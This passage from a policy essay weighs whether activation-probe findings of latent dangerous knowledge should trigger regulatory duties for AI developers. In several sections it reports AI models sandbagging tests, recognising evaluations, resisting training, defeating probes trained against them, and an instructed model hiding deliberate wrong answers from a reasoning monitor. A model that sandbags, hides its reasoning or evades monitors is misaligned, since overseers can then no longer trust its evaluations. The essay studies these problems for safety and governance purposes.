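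That argument has limits. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced it had found no sign of dangerous virological knowledge, while holding a well-validated probe result to the contrary, would probably risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that said only that the model had done poorly on behavioural tests of that knowledge would be safer. Large developers also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so a finding that formed part of such an assessment could reach the state before the model's release.

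Latent knowledge would not normally count as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days. Most such incidents involve actual harm. The exception is when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it is excluded. Sandbagging on a virology test might still qualify, because that test was designed to measure knowledge, not to elicit deception. A probe could help show that the model knew the answers, but the developer would also need evidence that it deliberately hid them.

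SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. A researcher who believed that a company had concealed a serious internal finding could report it to the state's attorney general. The protection requires reasonable cause for the belief, and results from a probe tested without control tasks might not provide it.

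New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to the Californian law, with similar definitions and a published framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a company that released a model despite a credible internal finding might have had to defend the release itself. The amendments removed the ban, so the questions in New York will probably be much the same as in California: whether the finding formed part of an assessment, and whether the company's public statements were misleading without it.

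Government institutes have contributed research on internal evidence, but they cannot impose duties on developers. The UK AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, and its American counterpart has tested models under agreements with the companies. The British researchers advise developers to train away possible sandbagging. A developer that ignored this advice would not break British law, but if it had signed the European code, it might have to explain how else it had minimised that risk.

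## Arguments for and against letting internal evidence trigger obligations

European law gives the Commission ways to obtain a finding like the virology probe's, but neither the law nor the companies' frameworks settle whether such a finding should create duties. Most published debate is about related questions, such as the limits of behavioural tests, the effects of training models against probes, and manufacturers' reluctance to study their own products. The numbered arguments here are therefore reconstructions. The people and works named with each argument support its main premises, but few draw a conclusion about internal evidence. The possible duties range from running another test to halting development, so an argument can justify one duty without justifying the others.

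### What someone with the weights could extract

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, supply most of the premises for the first argument in favour:

1. A capability threshold should reflect the most that an adversary could get out of a model.
2. A behavioural test establishes only the least that the model can do.
3. Someone who obtains the weights can train the model and build tools around it, and may get more out of it than the testers did.
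4. Internal evidence can reveal some of what the testers missed, so it should count towards the threshold.

A test can greatly understate what a model can do. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that with better software around it, the same model exploited 71 percent with one attempt and all of them with several. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) supports the first premise on legal grounds, arguing that general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, whatever use their developers intend.

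The benchmark example also shows that the move to internal evidence is the weak step in the argument. GPT-4 Turbo needed better tools, not more facts, so a probe for facts would probably not have predicted the jump. A probe can also find knowledge that no attacker manages to use. However, further training has restored knowledge that developers had tried to remove, so encoded knowledge does sometimes become usable. The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion, that a successful probe is a reason to think a low score understates the model's ability, though it does not show by how much.

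### Knowledge that nobody can use

An opponent can accept all this and still deny that encoded knowledge matters:

1. Thresholds exist to prevent harm to people.
2. A fact encoded in a model harms nobody until someone can extract it and act on it.
3. A probe shows only that the fact is encoded.
4. So a probe result should not trigger obligations by itself.

Basu and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view, although they do not apply it to thresholds. They could read medical hazards from a model's activations but could rarely correct its answers. They warn that transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and in American guidance on medical software rest on the assumption that people who can detect a model's errors can also correct them.

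The second premise, that latent knowledge harms nobody while it stays latent, is true, but it doesn't show that precautions can wait. A vial of smallpox in a locked freezer harms nobody either, and laboratories still have to guard it, because guarding it after a theft would be too late. The opponent can answer that everyone knows what smallpox does, whereas nobody knows whether anyone could use what a probe has found. The dispute therefore depends on how often encoded knowledge becomes usable.

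There is little evidence on that. Yang and colleagues read words such as "phishing" from a small model's internals when it refused requests. After they trained the model on 200 harmful examples, such words appeared in its answers to the same requests in a few cases. But they selected these cases, and a model that complied with such requests would probably have used the words anyway. For now, the objection is a good reason not to halt a release because of a probe alone, but it does not justify skipping an investigation.

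### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural evidence has its own weakness if a model can tell when someone is testing it:

1. A model that recognises a test may perform differently on it than in ordinary use.
2. If it does, a low score is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.
3. A model can control its answers more easily than its activations.
4. So assessors should give weight to internal evidence when a model may have recognised the test.

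Barnett and Thiergart accept the first two premises. They describe a model that recognises a test of its hacking skills and deliberately does badly, so that its developer adopts inadequate security. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies report how well a model can distinguish a test from real use and how much of its reasoning is in readable text.

The third premise is the weakest. A model that refuses before it retrieves any facts can leave a probe nothing to find, even without controlling its activations. This does not defeat the argument, however, because internal evidence is useful as long as it tends to fail for different reasons than test scores do.

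A larger difficulty is that an internal sign of test recognition undermines any rule-out that relied on the test but doesn't show that the model knows virology. The natural response is to run a better test and treat the model's knowledge as an open question until then.

### Whether further training makes probes unnecessary

If a better test is the answer, internal evidence may be superfluous:

1. The worry raised by a successful probe is that someone could bring the knowledge out.
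2. Further training tests this directly, by trying to bring it out.
3. The result is behavioural evidence, which the companies' frameworks already accept.
4. So threshold decisions do not need internal evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game supports this argument, because training on a single correct answer exposed more hidden ability than any internal method. Barnett and Thiergart dispute the second premise. Testers can train a model on known software flaws, but they have no examples of undiscovered ones, so they cannot train the model to reveal what it knows about those. The same would be true of a novel pathogen. But a labelled probe also needs known answers, so it does not easily avoid the problem.

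A model might also resist the training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) cites experiments on models that researchers built to resist training by reward. The models avoided trying the behaviour that would have earned reward, so the training had little to reinforce. Failing to elicit a capability from such a model would wrongly suggest that the model lacked it, and a probe might give the only warning.

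Probes can also save testers time. Testers could train a model on many different sets of examples, with many different settings, and each run takes time. Yang and colleagues argue for reading the activations first when there are too many options to try or when the records of earlier training are missing. A positive reading on virology could lead testers to focus their training runs there instead of on chemistry.

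For known threats, the objection is right about the final decision. If testers can run the training, they should give its result more weight than the probe's, though the probe's result can still be a reason to run the training.

### Claims that a developer has removed knowledge

Internal evidence has a more direct role when the developer's own safety case is about what the model contains:

1. A developer argues that its model is safe because it has removed the dangerous knowledge.
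2. This is a claim about what the weights contain, and not only about how the model answers.
3. Internal evidence can show that the knowledge is still there.
4. So it can refute the claim, and the developer should lose any relief that depended on it.

The closest published view comes from Yang and colleagues, who recommend internal audits alongside tests of a model's outputs because two models with the same refusal behavior can differ internally. They studied refusal rather than removal, so they do not endorse the argument as it stands.

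A developer would probably contest the third premise by arguing that the probe had learned a shortcut. But the developer can test this, because it has a copy of the model from before the removal. If the same kind of probe does as well after the removal as before, and fails on a model that never saw the dangerous material, the knowledge has probably survived.

The developer could then make the weaker claim that the knowledge remains but nobody can recover it. A probe cannot refute this claim, but further training might, by recovering the knowledge. Even a complete refutation would remove only one reason for thinking the model safe, without showing that the model has crossed a threshold. Within these limits, this is the most secure argument in favour because it does not depend on a link between internal readings and uplift.

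### Acting on weak evidence of severe harm

Some would act on a probe result despite its uncertainty, because of what is at stake:

1. A biological weapon could cause severe and irreversible harm.
2. When possible harm is severe and irreversible, society should act on weaker evidence than it would otherwise require.
3. A successful probe is at least weak evidence of danger.
4. So it should trigger obligations.

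*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. It also calls for efficient ways to infer abilities that a model suppresses, which is the purpose of a probe.

The second premise does not specify how much weaker the evidence may be, and without a limit it could justify any measure against any conceivable catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a positive reading leaves a 31 percent chance that a model has dangerous knowledge. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that someone could extract this knowledge, and then a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would cause $10 billion of harm they could not have caused without it. The expected harm is

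0.31 × 0.1 × 0.001 × $10 billion = $310,000

On these figures, another $50,000 of testing could be worthwhile if the company acted on the result, but a $20 million delay would not be. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $31 million, and the delay could be worthwhile too. People who disagree about how bad the worst case could be will therefore disagree about the rule, even if they trust the probe equally.

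In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which restricts what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

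Their opponents may accept this. Casper and colleagues quote an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, who want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". A duty to document a probe result and test further is hardly a highly committal policy. However, Casper and colleagues argue that process rules impose little burden using the example of a requirement to register large models, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork. Weeks of extra testing before a release would be a greater burden.

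### False alarms about ordinary biology

The cost of acting on weak evidence would fall partly on models that pose no danger:

1. Much of the knowledge that would help someone make a weapon is ordinary biology.
2. A probe for that knowledge will therefore flag many models that are merely good at biology.
3. Their developers and users would bear the cost of delays and restrictions.
4. So internal evidence should not trigger obligations.

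*The Singapore Consensus* supports the first premise, noting that some laboratory protocols serve both harmless and harmful experiments and that people can break some harmful tasks into individually harmless steps. A low base rate makes the problem worse. In the earlier illustration, where one model in ten had the dangerous knowledge, most of the models the probe flagged did not have it.

The second premise depends on what the researcher probes for. A probe that separates correct from incorrect versions of one specialised step will flag fewer models than one that detects general skill in virology. A researcher could run the same kind of probe on an older model that has been public for years without apparent harm. If the older model does equally well, the new finding is weak evidence of added danger.

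Multiple-choice tests have the same defect, since a model can score well on virology questions by knowing textbook virology. But testers can follow up either a high score or a probe result with tasks and uplift studies. The objection therefore counts against any rule that restricts a model on the first positive result, whether from a probe or a multiple-choice test.

### When looking creates duties

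The most practical objection concerns how companies would respond to such a rule:

1. If an internal finding triggers obligations, a company that looks inside its models takes a risk that other companies avoid.
2. Companies choose whether to look, and can also train a model until a probe no longer responds.
3. So the rule would lead them to look less, or to ruin the tools they look with.
4. This loss could outweigh whatever the rule achieved.

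Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled the first part of the problem for ordinary products. In their model, a firm can pay a cost k to learn how much harm, h, its product is likely to cause. Let π(h) be the firm's profit when customers know h, and let E mean an average over the possible values. If the law makes firms disclose what they learn, a firm will look only when

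k ≤ E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

The first term is the average profit of a firm that looks and reports the result. The second is the profit of a firm that does not look, whose customers assume an average level of harm.

Suppose that a test is equally likely to give a good or a bad result, and that the firm earns 100 after a good result, 20 after a bad one and 50 if it does not test. If it must disclose the result, testing brings in 60 on average, so the test is worth 10. If the firm could hide a bad result, customers would grow somewhat suspicious of silence, and a silent firm might earn 40 whether or not it had tested. Testing would then bring in 70 on average, so the test would be worth 30. A firm whose test cost 20 would therefore run it only if it could hide a bad result.

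Polinsky and Shavell consider only a duty to disclose, but a capability threshold would also require safeguards. If these cost the firm another 30 after a bad result, it would earn 45 on average by testing and 50 by not testing, so it would avoid the test even if it were free.

Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that American environmental law created this problem. Most companies had no duty to study the harm their activities might do, and those that studied it anyway risked more regulation. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the other side in court. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises research in which individuals similarly avoided information that would have made a selfish choice harder to justify.

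Several writers expect AI companies to respond likewise. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that commercial incentives may keep companies from thoroughly researching or publicising findings that could affect how regulators treat their products. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that prescribing particular safety measures would discourage developers from investing in better ones. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), outside researchers may also hesitate to report a dangerous capability to the government, because confirming it could be a crime. None of these sources measures how AI companies respond to a duty based on internal findings. Companies also have their own reasons to look inside their models, such as monitoring for misbehaviour, so research would probably shrink most on the subjects the rule covered.

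The second premise assumes that companies can choose whether to look, but a regulator could require them to. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, compulsory disclosure would not discourage them from gathering it. But regulators usually know too little to do this well. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. A company required to run a probe could similarly run a poor one and report that it found nothing.

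Several measures would make this harder. Wagner proposes penalties for concealment, standard information requirements and government-funded research. Casper and colleagues want companies to produce records that regulators and courts can examine. A regulator could also refuse to assume that an untested model is safe. In the example above, a company benefits from not testing because customers assume that an untested product is average. If an untested model had to meet the same requirements as one with a bad result, companies would have a reason to test.

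### Training a model until the probe is silent

A company required to inspect its model's internals could still train the model to satisfy the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports experiments that trained small open models against a probe for harmfulness. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the model learned to satisfy it but still gave harmful answers. Harmful answers became much rarer when they kept updating the probe as the model changed.

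After a model was trained with updated probes, a completely new probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before. The same was true of dishonesty in a separate experiment. An assessor should therefore train a new probe on the finished model instead of relying on the company's old one. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) investigates a similar safeguard, in which researchers train a model against one set of probes and check the result with another set kept out of training.

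A probe can also fail without anyone trying to defeat it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of research on training with internal signals, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during ordinary training. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe trained on examples from the same tasks detected the cheating perfectly. The review recommends that developers always keep some measures out of training and choose ones unlikely to fail together with the measures they train on.

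Companies may find it difficult to keep a measure out of training even when they intend to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes training that accidentally put pressure on a model's written reasoning, and warns that other held-out measures are vulnerable to similar accidents. So a regulator who found that a probe had stopped working would need more evidence before accusing a company of bad faith.

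These experiments concern harmfulness, honesty and cheating, so they do not establish that a new probe would find virology knowledge in a model that a company had trained against virology probes. The objection therefore defeats a rule that relies on one fixed, published probe, but it is much weaker against a rule that has assessors build their own.

### Findings that outsiders cannot check

That answer requires assessors who have access to the model, which leads to the last objection:

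1. An obligation should rest on evidence that someone other than the company can check.
2. Checking an internal finding requires access to the model's activations and the skill to interpret them.
3. Most outsiders lack one or both.
4. So internal findings should not trigger obligations.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) comes close to the first premise when it argues that transparency and auditability matter for safety because they affect whether anyone can independently check a developer's claims. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) is more optimistic about the third. It envisions certification bodies that confirm claims about a model by running reproducible experiments on its internals, and insurers that use the same kind of evidence to assess risk. Outside evaluators have not had the access to closed models that such experiments would require.

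Lack of access reflects current arrangements, however, which can change, and the European Commission can now demand a model's weights. *The Singapore Consensus* describes an ideal arrangement in which evaluators cannot directly access the weights and the developer cannot learn which tests they ran. It says secure audit systems are possible, though researchers still have to work out how much access each test needs.

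Internal inspection requires skill that is hard to supply, and even two competent teams might reach opposite conclusions if they choose different layers or label the questions differently. A regulator could deal with this by asking a second team to repeat the work on questions the company had never seen, and by giving little weight to a result the second team could not reproduce.

The objection is also weaker when a company reports a dangerous finding about its own model. The company has little reason to invent such a finding, so a regulator could reasonably order more tests before anyone had reproduced it. The regulator would have far more reason to check a finding that the model was safe.

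### Why a clean reading counts for less

If a positive probe result makes it more likely that a model has some knowledge, a negative result must make it less likely, and so counts in the model's favour. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose a probe flags 30 percent of the models that have the knowledge and 2 percent of those that lack it. If the probability that a model has the knowledge is 50 percent before the test, a positive result raises it to 94 percent, while a negative result lowers it only to 42 percent.

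Many internal tools may likewise be better at finding knowledge than at ruling it out. A researcher can find knowledge with one suitable tool in the right place, but would have to try every tool in every place to rule it out. Basu and colleagues also used a lens that translates activations into likely words. Words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" appeared in the lens's top 100 for only 1 of the 65 hazardous cases that the model flagged, and for none of the 79 that it missed. Someone with only that tool might have missed the signal that the probe clearly picked up. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the problem of verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights.

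A behavioural test that finds nothing is inconclusive for the same reason, but an internal inspection that finds nothing has two further weaknesses. A model that lacks a fact may still help a user who supplies it, as the models trained on filtered data did. A company that wants this result could also try several probes and report only one that found nothing.

False alarms and false reassurances also differ in how much harm they do. If a regulator responds to a false alarm by ordering more tests, the company loses some time and money. If a false reassurance leads a company to omit safeguards, it may learn of the mistake only after someone has misused the model. A rule can therefore let a positive reading start an investigation without letting a negative reading end one.

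An inspection that finds no dangerous knowledge deserves more credit when the assessor can show that the method would have found such knowledge if it were there. For example, the assessor could check that the same kind of probe detects harmless biology that the model demonstrably knows, and that further training also fails to bring out the dangerous facts. The result could then strengthen the case that the model is below the threshold, if behavioural tests already support that conclusion well, but it should never outweigh the model's success on a dangerous task.

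### How the form of release changes the balance

The same probe result can justify different responses depending on who could get at the weights.

| | Users reach the model only through the company's interface | The same, but someone might steal the weights | The company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might bring out latent knowledge | Users with clever prompts or software | Those users, and a thief who retrains the model | Anyone with the skill and computing power to retrain it |
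| Whether the company can correct a mistake | Yes, by changing filters or withdrawing the model | Not on the stolen copy | Not on copies that others have downloaded |
| Who can check the finding | The company and anyone it admits, or a regulator with legal powers | The same | Anyone with suitable skill |

The objection that encoded facts harm nobody is strongest when users can reach a model only through an interface. Testers can examine versions without refusals and train the model further. Users normally cannot do either, so if testers fail to draw out the knowledge, most users probably will too. The company can also watch for new ways of drawing it out and respond to them. An internal finding is still a reason to test more thoroughly, but it is a weak reason to withhold the model unless the company lets customers train the model on their own data, which makes the case for withholding it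 stronger.

This reasoning depends on security. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators lose their advantage if an attacker obtains the weights, and they cite experts who think determined states could steal them from leading developers. But a state with its own weapons scientists might gain little from a model's latent knowledge of virology, and might find it easier to pursue its aims directly. The danger is greater if the state passes the weights to people without such expertise, or if the model contains knowledge that the state's scientists lack. A positive reading on a closed model is therefore a stronger reason for the company to guard the weights closely than to keep the model from users.

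Latent knowledge matters more when a company publishes a model's weights, because an adversary can then retrain the model in private, with no filter in the way, and try again whenever someone invents a better method. Publication also weakens two of the objections. Outsiders can repeat the company's probe, and a company that chose not to look would risk others finding the knowledge, though by then it would be too late to keep the weights private. An unexplained positive reading therefore justifies more delay before publishing weights than before launching a chat service, at least until testers have tried to retrain the model as an adversary would.

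## Which obligations internal evidence could trigger

Companies have already taken on obligations because of dangers they had not confirmed. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so in August 2026 with Astra. Their published reasons were all behavioural, but the decisions are useful precedents because a company that found unexplained knowledge inside a model could likewise neither confirm nor rule out that the model was dangerous.

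### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stricter protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it explained that these protections also applied to any model it had not yet found to be far enough below a threshold.

Anthropic's biological tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant added risk. The result was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. In two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as evidence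 that the model had not reached the threshold, a score above 80 percent as evidence that it had, and anything between as a reason for more evaluation. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards that followed. Classifiers screened users' questions and the model's answers, outsiders could earn rewards for reporting ways around them, and more than 100 security controls protected the weights. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions and use some extra computing power. It also reserved the right to switch the measures off if it later found the model was below the threshold.

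Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, judged that such tests were not strong evidence that a model could help an amateur build a weapon. They noted that five times a score of 25 percent is 125 percent, and that Anthropic had not explained whether a score above 100 percent was possible. They still thought the precaution was largely justified, because the danger remained plausible given the test results.

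Later testing did not settle the matter. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks modelled on the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. Only 5.2 percent of the group with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The benefit was much clearer on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices'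 accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

Neither study isolates the effect of Opus 4. If a large trial leaves this much doubt, a rule that requires safeguards until a company proves its model harmless could keep them in place indefinitely.

### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert judgment.

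OpenAI tightened security around Astra's weights, monitored all of its tool use, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of these activities were still on hold. It also paused some training for two weeks and did not restart its largest run until 28 August. The break-in at Hugging Face was also a reason for these delays, so it is unclear how much delay the Astra decision alone caused.

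By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra worked unaided for 29 hours to break into a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

Outside tests mostly supported the precaution. Irregular, a security company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models, with their safeguards disabled, compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Irregular's result leaves some room to dispute the Critical rating, but OpenAI was right to act before it confirmed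 the danger.

OpenAI resolved its doubt in 25 days partly because hacking is easy to test directly. A working exploit proves the ability, and testers can produce one safely in a laboratory. They cannot safely do the same with a biological weapon, so doubts raised by a virology probe would probably last longer.

As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology. Because refusals can hide what a model knows, OpenAI counts them as correct answers when it calculates an upper bound on a score. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63 to 90 percent, past the indicative threshold of 80. OpenAI identifies the refusals with what it calls "probes" but does not say whether these read activations. If they do, OpenAI already uses internal evidence in a score it compares with a threshold, though only to identify which questions the model declined.

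### Five possible rules

A regulator, or a company writing its own framework, could give internal evidence anything from no weight to nearly decisive weight. The standards of proof in the table are suggestions, and they rise with the burden each rule imposes.

| Rule | Finding that suffices | Who decides | What rebuts it | Cost when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formal weight | None | The company, as it sees fit | Nothing to rebut | The company ignores a real warning and omits safeguards |
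| Recording and disclosure | A positive result on questions kept out of the probe's training | The company reports it to a regulator or outside reviewer | Nothing, but the company can add its own explanation | Paperwork, and some risk of leaking hazardous details |
| Further elicitation | The same result, after control tasks | The company's safety staff | Evidence that the probe learned a shortcut | Days or weeks of unnecessary testing |
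| Blocked rule-out | A result that a second team reproduces with its own questions | The company's safety panel, advised by an outside evaluator | A shortcut, or an agreed programme of elicitation that brings out nothing dangerous | Safeguards on a harmless model, and perhaps a late release |
| Rebuttable presumption | A reproduced result, plus evidence that the model uses the information | A regulator | Proof from the company that the model is below the threshold | The threshold's full obligations on a harmless model, possibly including a halt |

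Giving internal evidence no formal weight is closest to present practice. Its advantage is that nobody has a reason to avoid looking for such evidence. But if a probe finds something that the behavioural tests miss, the company has no duty to act on it.

A duty to record and disclose would be process regulation of the kind that Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell favour. The record should include negative probe results and the result of any later elicitation. Over several years, a regulator could then count how often positive readings were correct and begin to estimate the missing error rates. The hazardous details need not be public. Anthropic already withholds some biological results from publication but shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners.

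OpenAI's sandbagging clause comes close to requiring further elicitation, and the UK AI Security Institute's advice to train away possible sandbagging goes further. Such a rule has to specify a minimum effort, or a company could make one quick attempt and stop. For the virology probe, the minimum might be to test a version of the model that does not refuse, give it time to reason before answering, and do several training runs on harmless biology.

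Under the fourth rule, a company could not declare its model below the threshold until it had explained the finding. Low scores are less trustworthy when a model can hide that it is underperforming. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this in its written reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra did this only on instruction, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat a low score as conclusive when a probe contradicts it.

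If internal evidence prevents a company from ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold, the resulting burden depends on the framework. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, failing to rule out a threshold was enough to trigger the stricter standard, so such evidence would have burdened the company almost as much as a presumption that the model had crossed the threshold. A framework could instead require provisional safeguards, such as tighter security for the weights, until the company finished its tests.

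The closest legal parallel to a rebuttable presumption is the EU's compute rule, and staff who want flagged activity to continue under OpenAI's monitoring system bear a similar burden. But a presumption based on a probe would depend on a contested reading and could last for months. In biology, the company might never be able to rebut it, since even a trial with 153 people established little.

### When a duty is worth its cost

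A duty is worth imposing when

p × A > C

where p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, A is the expected harm the duty would avoid if it is, and C is what the duty costs. A probe reading changes only p, so the same reading can justify a cheap duty and not an expensive one.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of a probe's error rates, that a positive reading means a 31 percent chance that a model holds dangerous knowledge. If it does, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone could turn this knowledge into real uplift. The probability that the model is over the threshold is then 0.31 × 0.1, or 3.1 percent. Suppose also that a model over the threshold would cause $400 million of expected harm if the company released it without safeguards.

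The company has three options, described here with invented figures. It can add safeguards for $15 million, which would prevent 90 percent of the harm. It can halt the release for $60 million, which would prevent all of it. Or it can spend $0.5 million on further training and add the safeguards only if the training elicits the knowledge. This training test detects 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones.

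| Duty | Harm avoided if the model is over the threshold | Expected harm avoided at 3.1% | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then add safeguards if the result is positive | $288 million | $8.9 million | $1.6 million |
| Add safeguards at once | $360 million | $11.2 million | $15 million |
| Halt the release | $400 million | $12.4 million | $60 million |

Only testing is worth its cost. The $1.6 million includes the cost of the safeguards that the company would have to add if the test came back positive, which would happen about 7 percent of the time.

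A positive test would raise the probability to 34 percent. The safeguards would then avoid $122 million of expected harm for $15 million. With them in place, a halt would cost $60 million and prevent only the remaining tenth of the harm, worth about $14 million, so it would be a poor choice. If no safeguards were ready, however, a halt would avoid $135 million of expected harm and would be worthwhile. A regulator should therefore compare each duty with the next cheaper one, not only with doing nothing.

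These results depend heavily on the assumed harm. If the harm were $4 billion, the original 3.1 percent would justify safeguards before any further test, but still not a halt as well. People would act at lower probabilities if they thought a catastrophe was worse than its average cost suggests.

### Three findings under the five rules

The virology probe could lead to three different situations:

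- *Probe alone.* The probe is right on 80 percent of new questions and has passed the company's control tasks, but nobody else has repeated the work.
- *Causal confirmation.* A second team reproduces the result. When it removes the probe's direction from the activations, the model gets worse at predicting the next lines of laboratory notebooks. Removing a random direction has no such effect.
- *Failed elicitation.* The company trains copies of the model on harmless biology in several ways. Their scores on the 200 questions stay near chance, and experts who question them learn nothing useful.

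| Rule | Probe alone | Causal confirmation | Failed elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal weight | No duty | No duty | Counts as ordinary evidence that the model is below the threshold |
| Recording and disclosure | The company reports the probe and its controls | It adds the second team's results | It reports the failure alongside the probe |
| Further elicitation | The company must retrain and retest | The same, with reason to try harder | The company has met its duty |
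| Blocked rule-out | No block until a second team reproduces the result | The company cannot rule the threshold out | The block ends if the company tried as hard as a likely attacker would |
| Rebuttable presumption | Does not arise | Arises, with the threshold's full obligations | Rebuts the presumption if the regulator finds the attempts thorough enough |

The choice of rule matters most after causal confirmation, which still does not show that the model could write a working plan. Suppose confirmation raises the chance that the model holds dangerous knowledge to 64 percent and the chance that someone could turn that knowledge into uplift to 30 percent. The probability that the model is over the threshold is then about 19 percent. With the costs above, adding safeguards at once would have a net benefit of $54 million, slightly more than the $52 million from testing first. Also halting the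 release would still cost far more than it avoided. On these figures, blocking a rule-out and adding provisional safeguards would be proportionate, but a presumption that halted the release would not.

Failed elicitation is a stronger reason to forgo safeguards after a weak internal finding than after a strong one. If the company had only the probe result, a negative test would lower the probability from 3.1 percent to 0.7 percent, and safeguards would no longer be close to worthwhile. After causal confirmation, the same negative test would leave the probability at almost 5 percent. Safeguards would then cost $15 million and avoid $17 million of expected harm, so the company could reasonably keep them for a while, even though nobody had elicited dangerous knowledge from the model.

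The test's assumed 80 percent detection rate would also be too high for a model that resisted training. Attackers could keep retraining published weights, so a regulator could reasonably lift the block on a chat service but keep it on a public release of the same model's weights.

### Protection for companies that look and report

Any rule stronger than the weakest gives companies some reason not to inspect their models. Companies' own thresholds have had a similar effect. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, which would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause and introduced regular Risk Reports. Williams and Freund see value in the added transparency but note that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

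Environmental law offers one model for protecting companies that report. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine when a firm discovers a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it. The agency can still recover any profit the firm made from the violation. A regulator could promise not to penalise an AI company for releasing a model before finding the latent knowledge, if the company reported the finding and ran the required tests. The company should still have to apply safeguards, because the danger is the same however the company learned of it.

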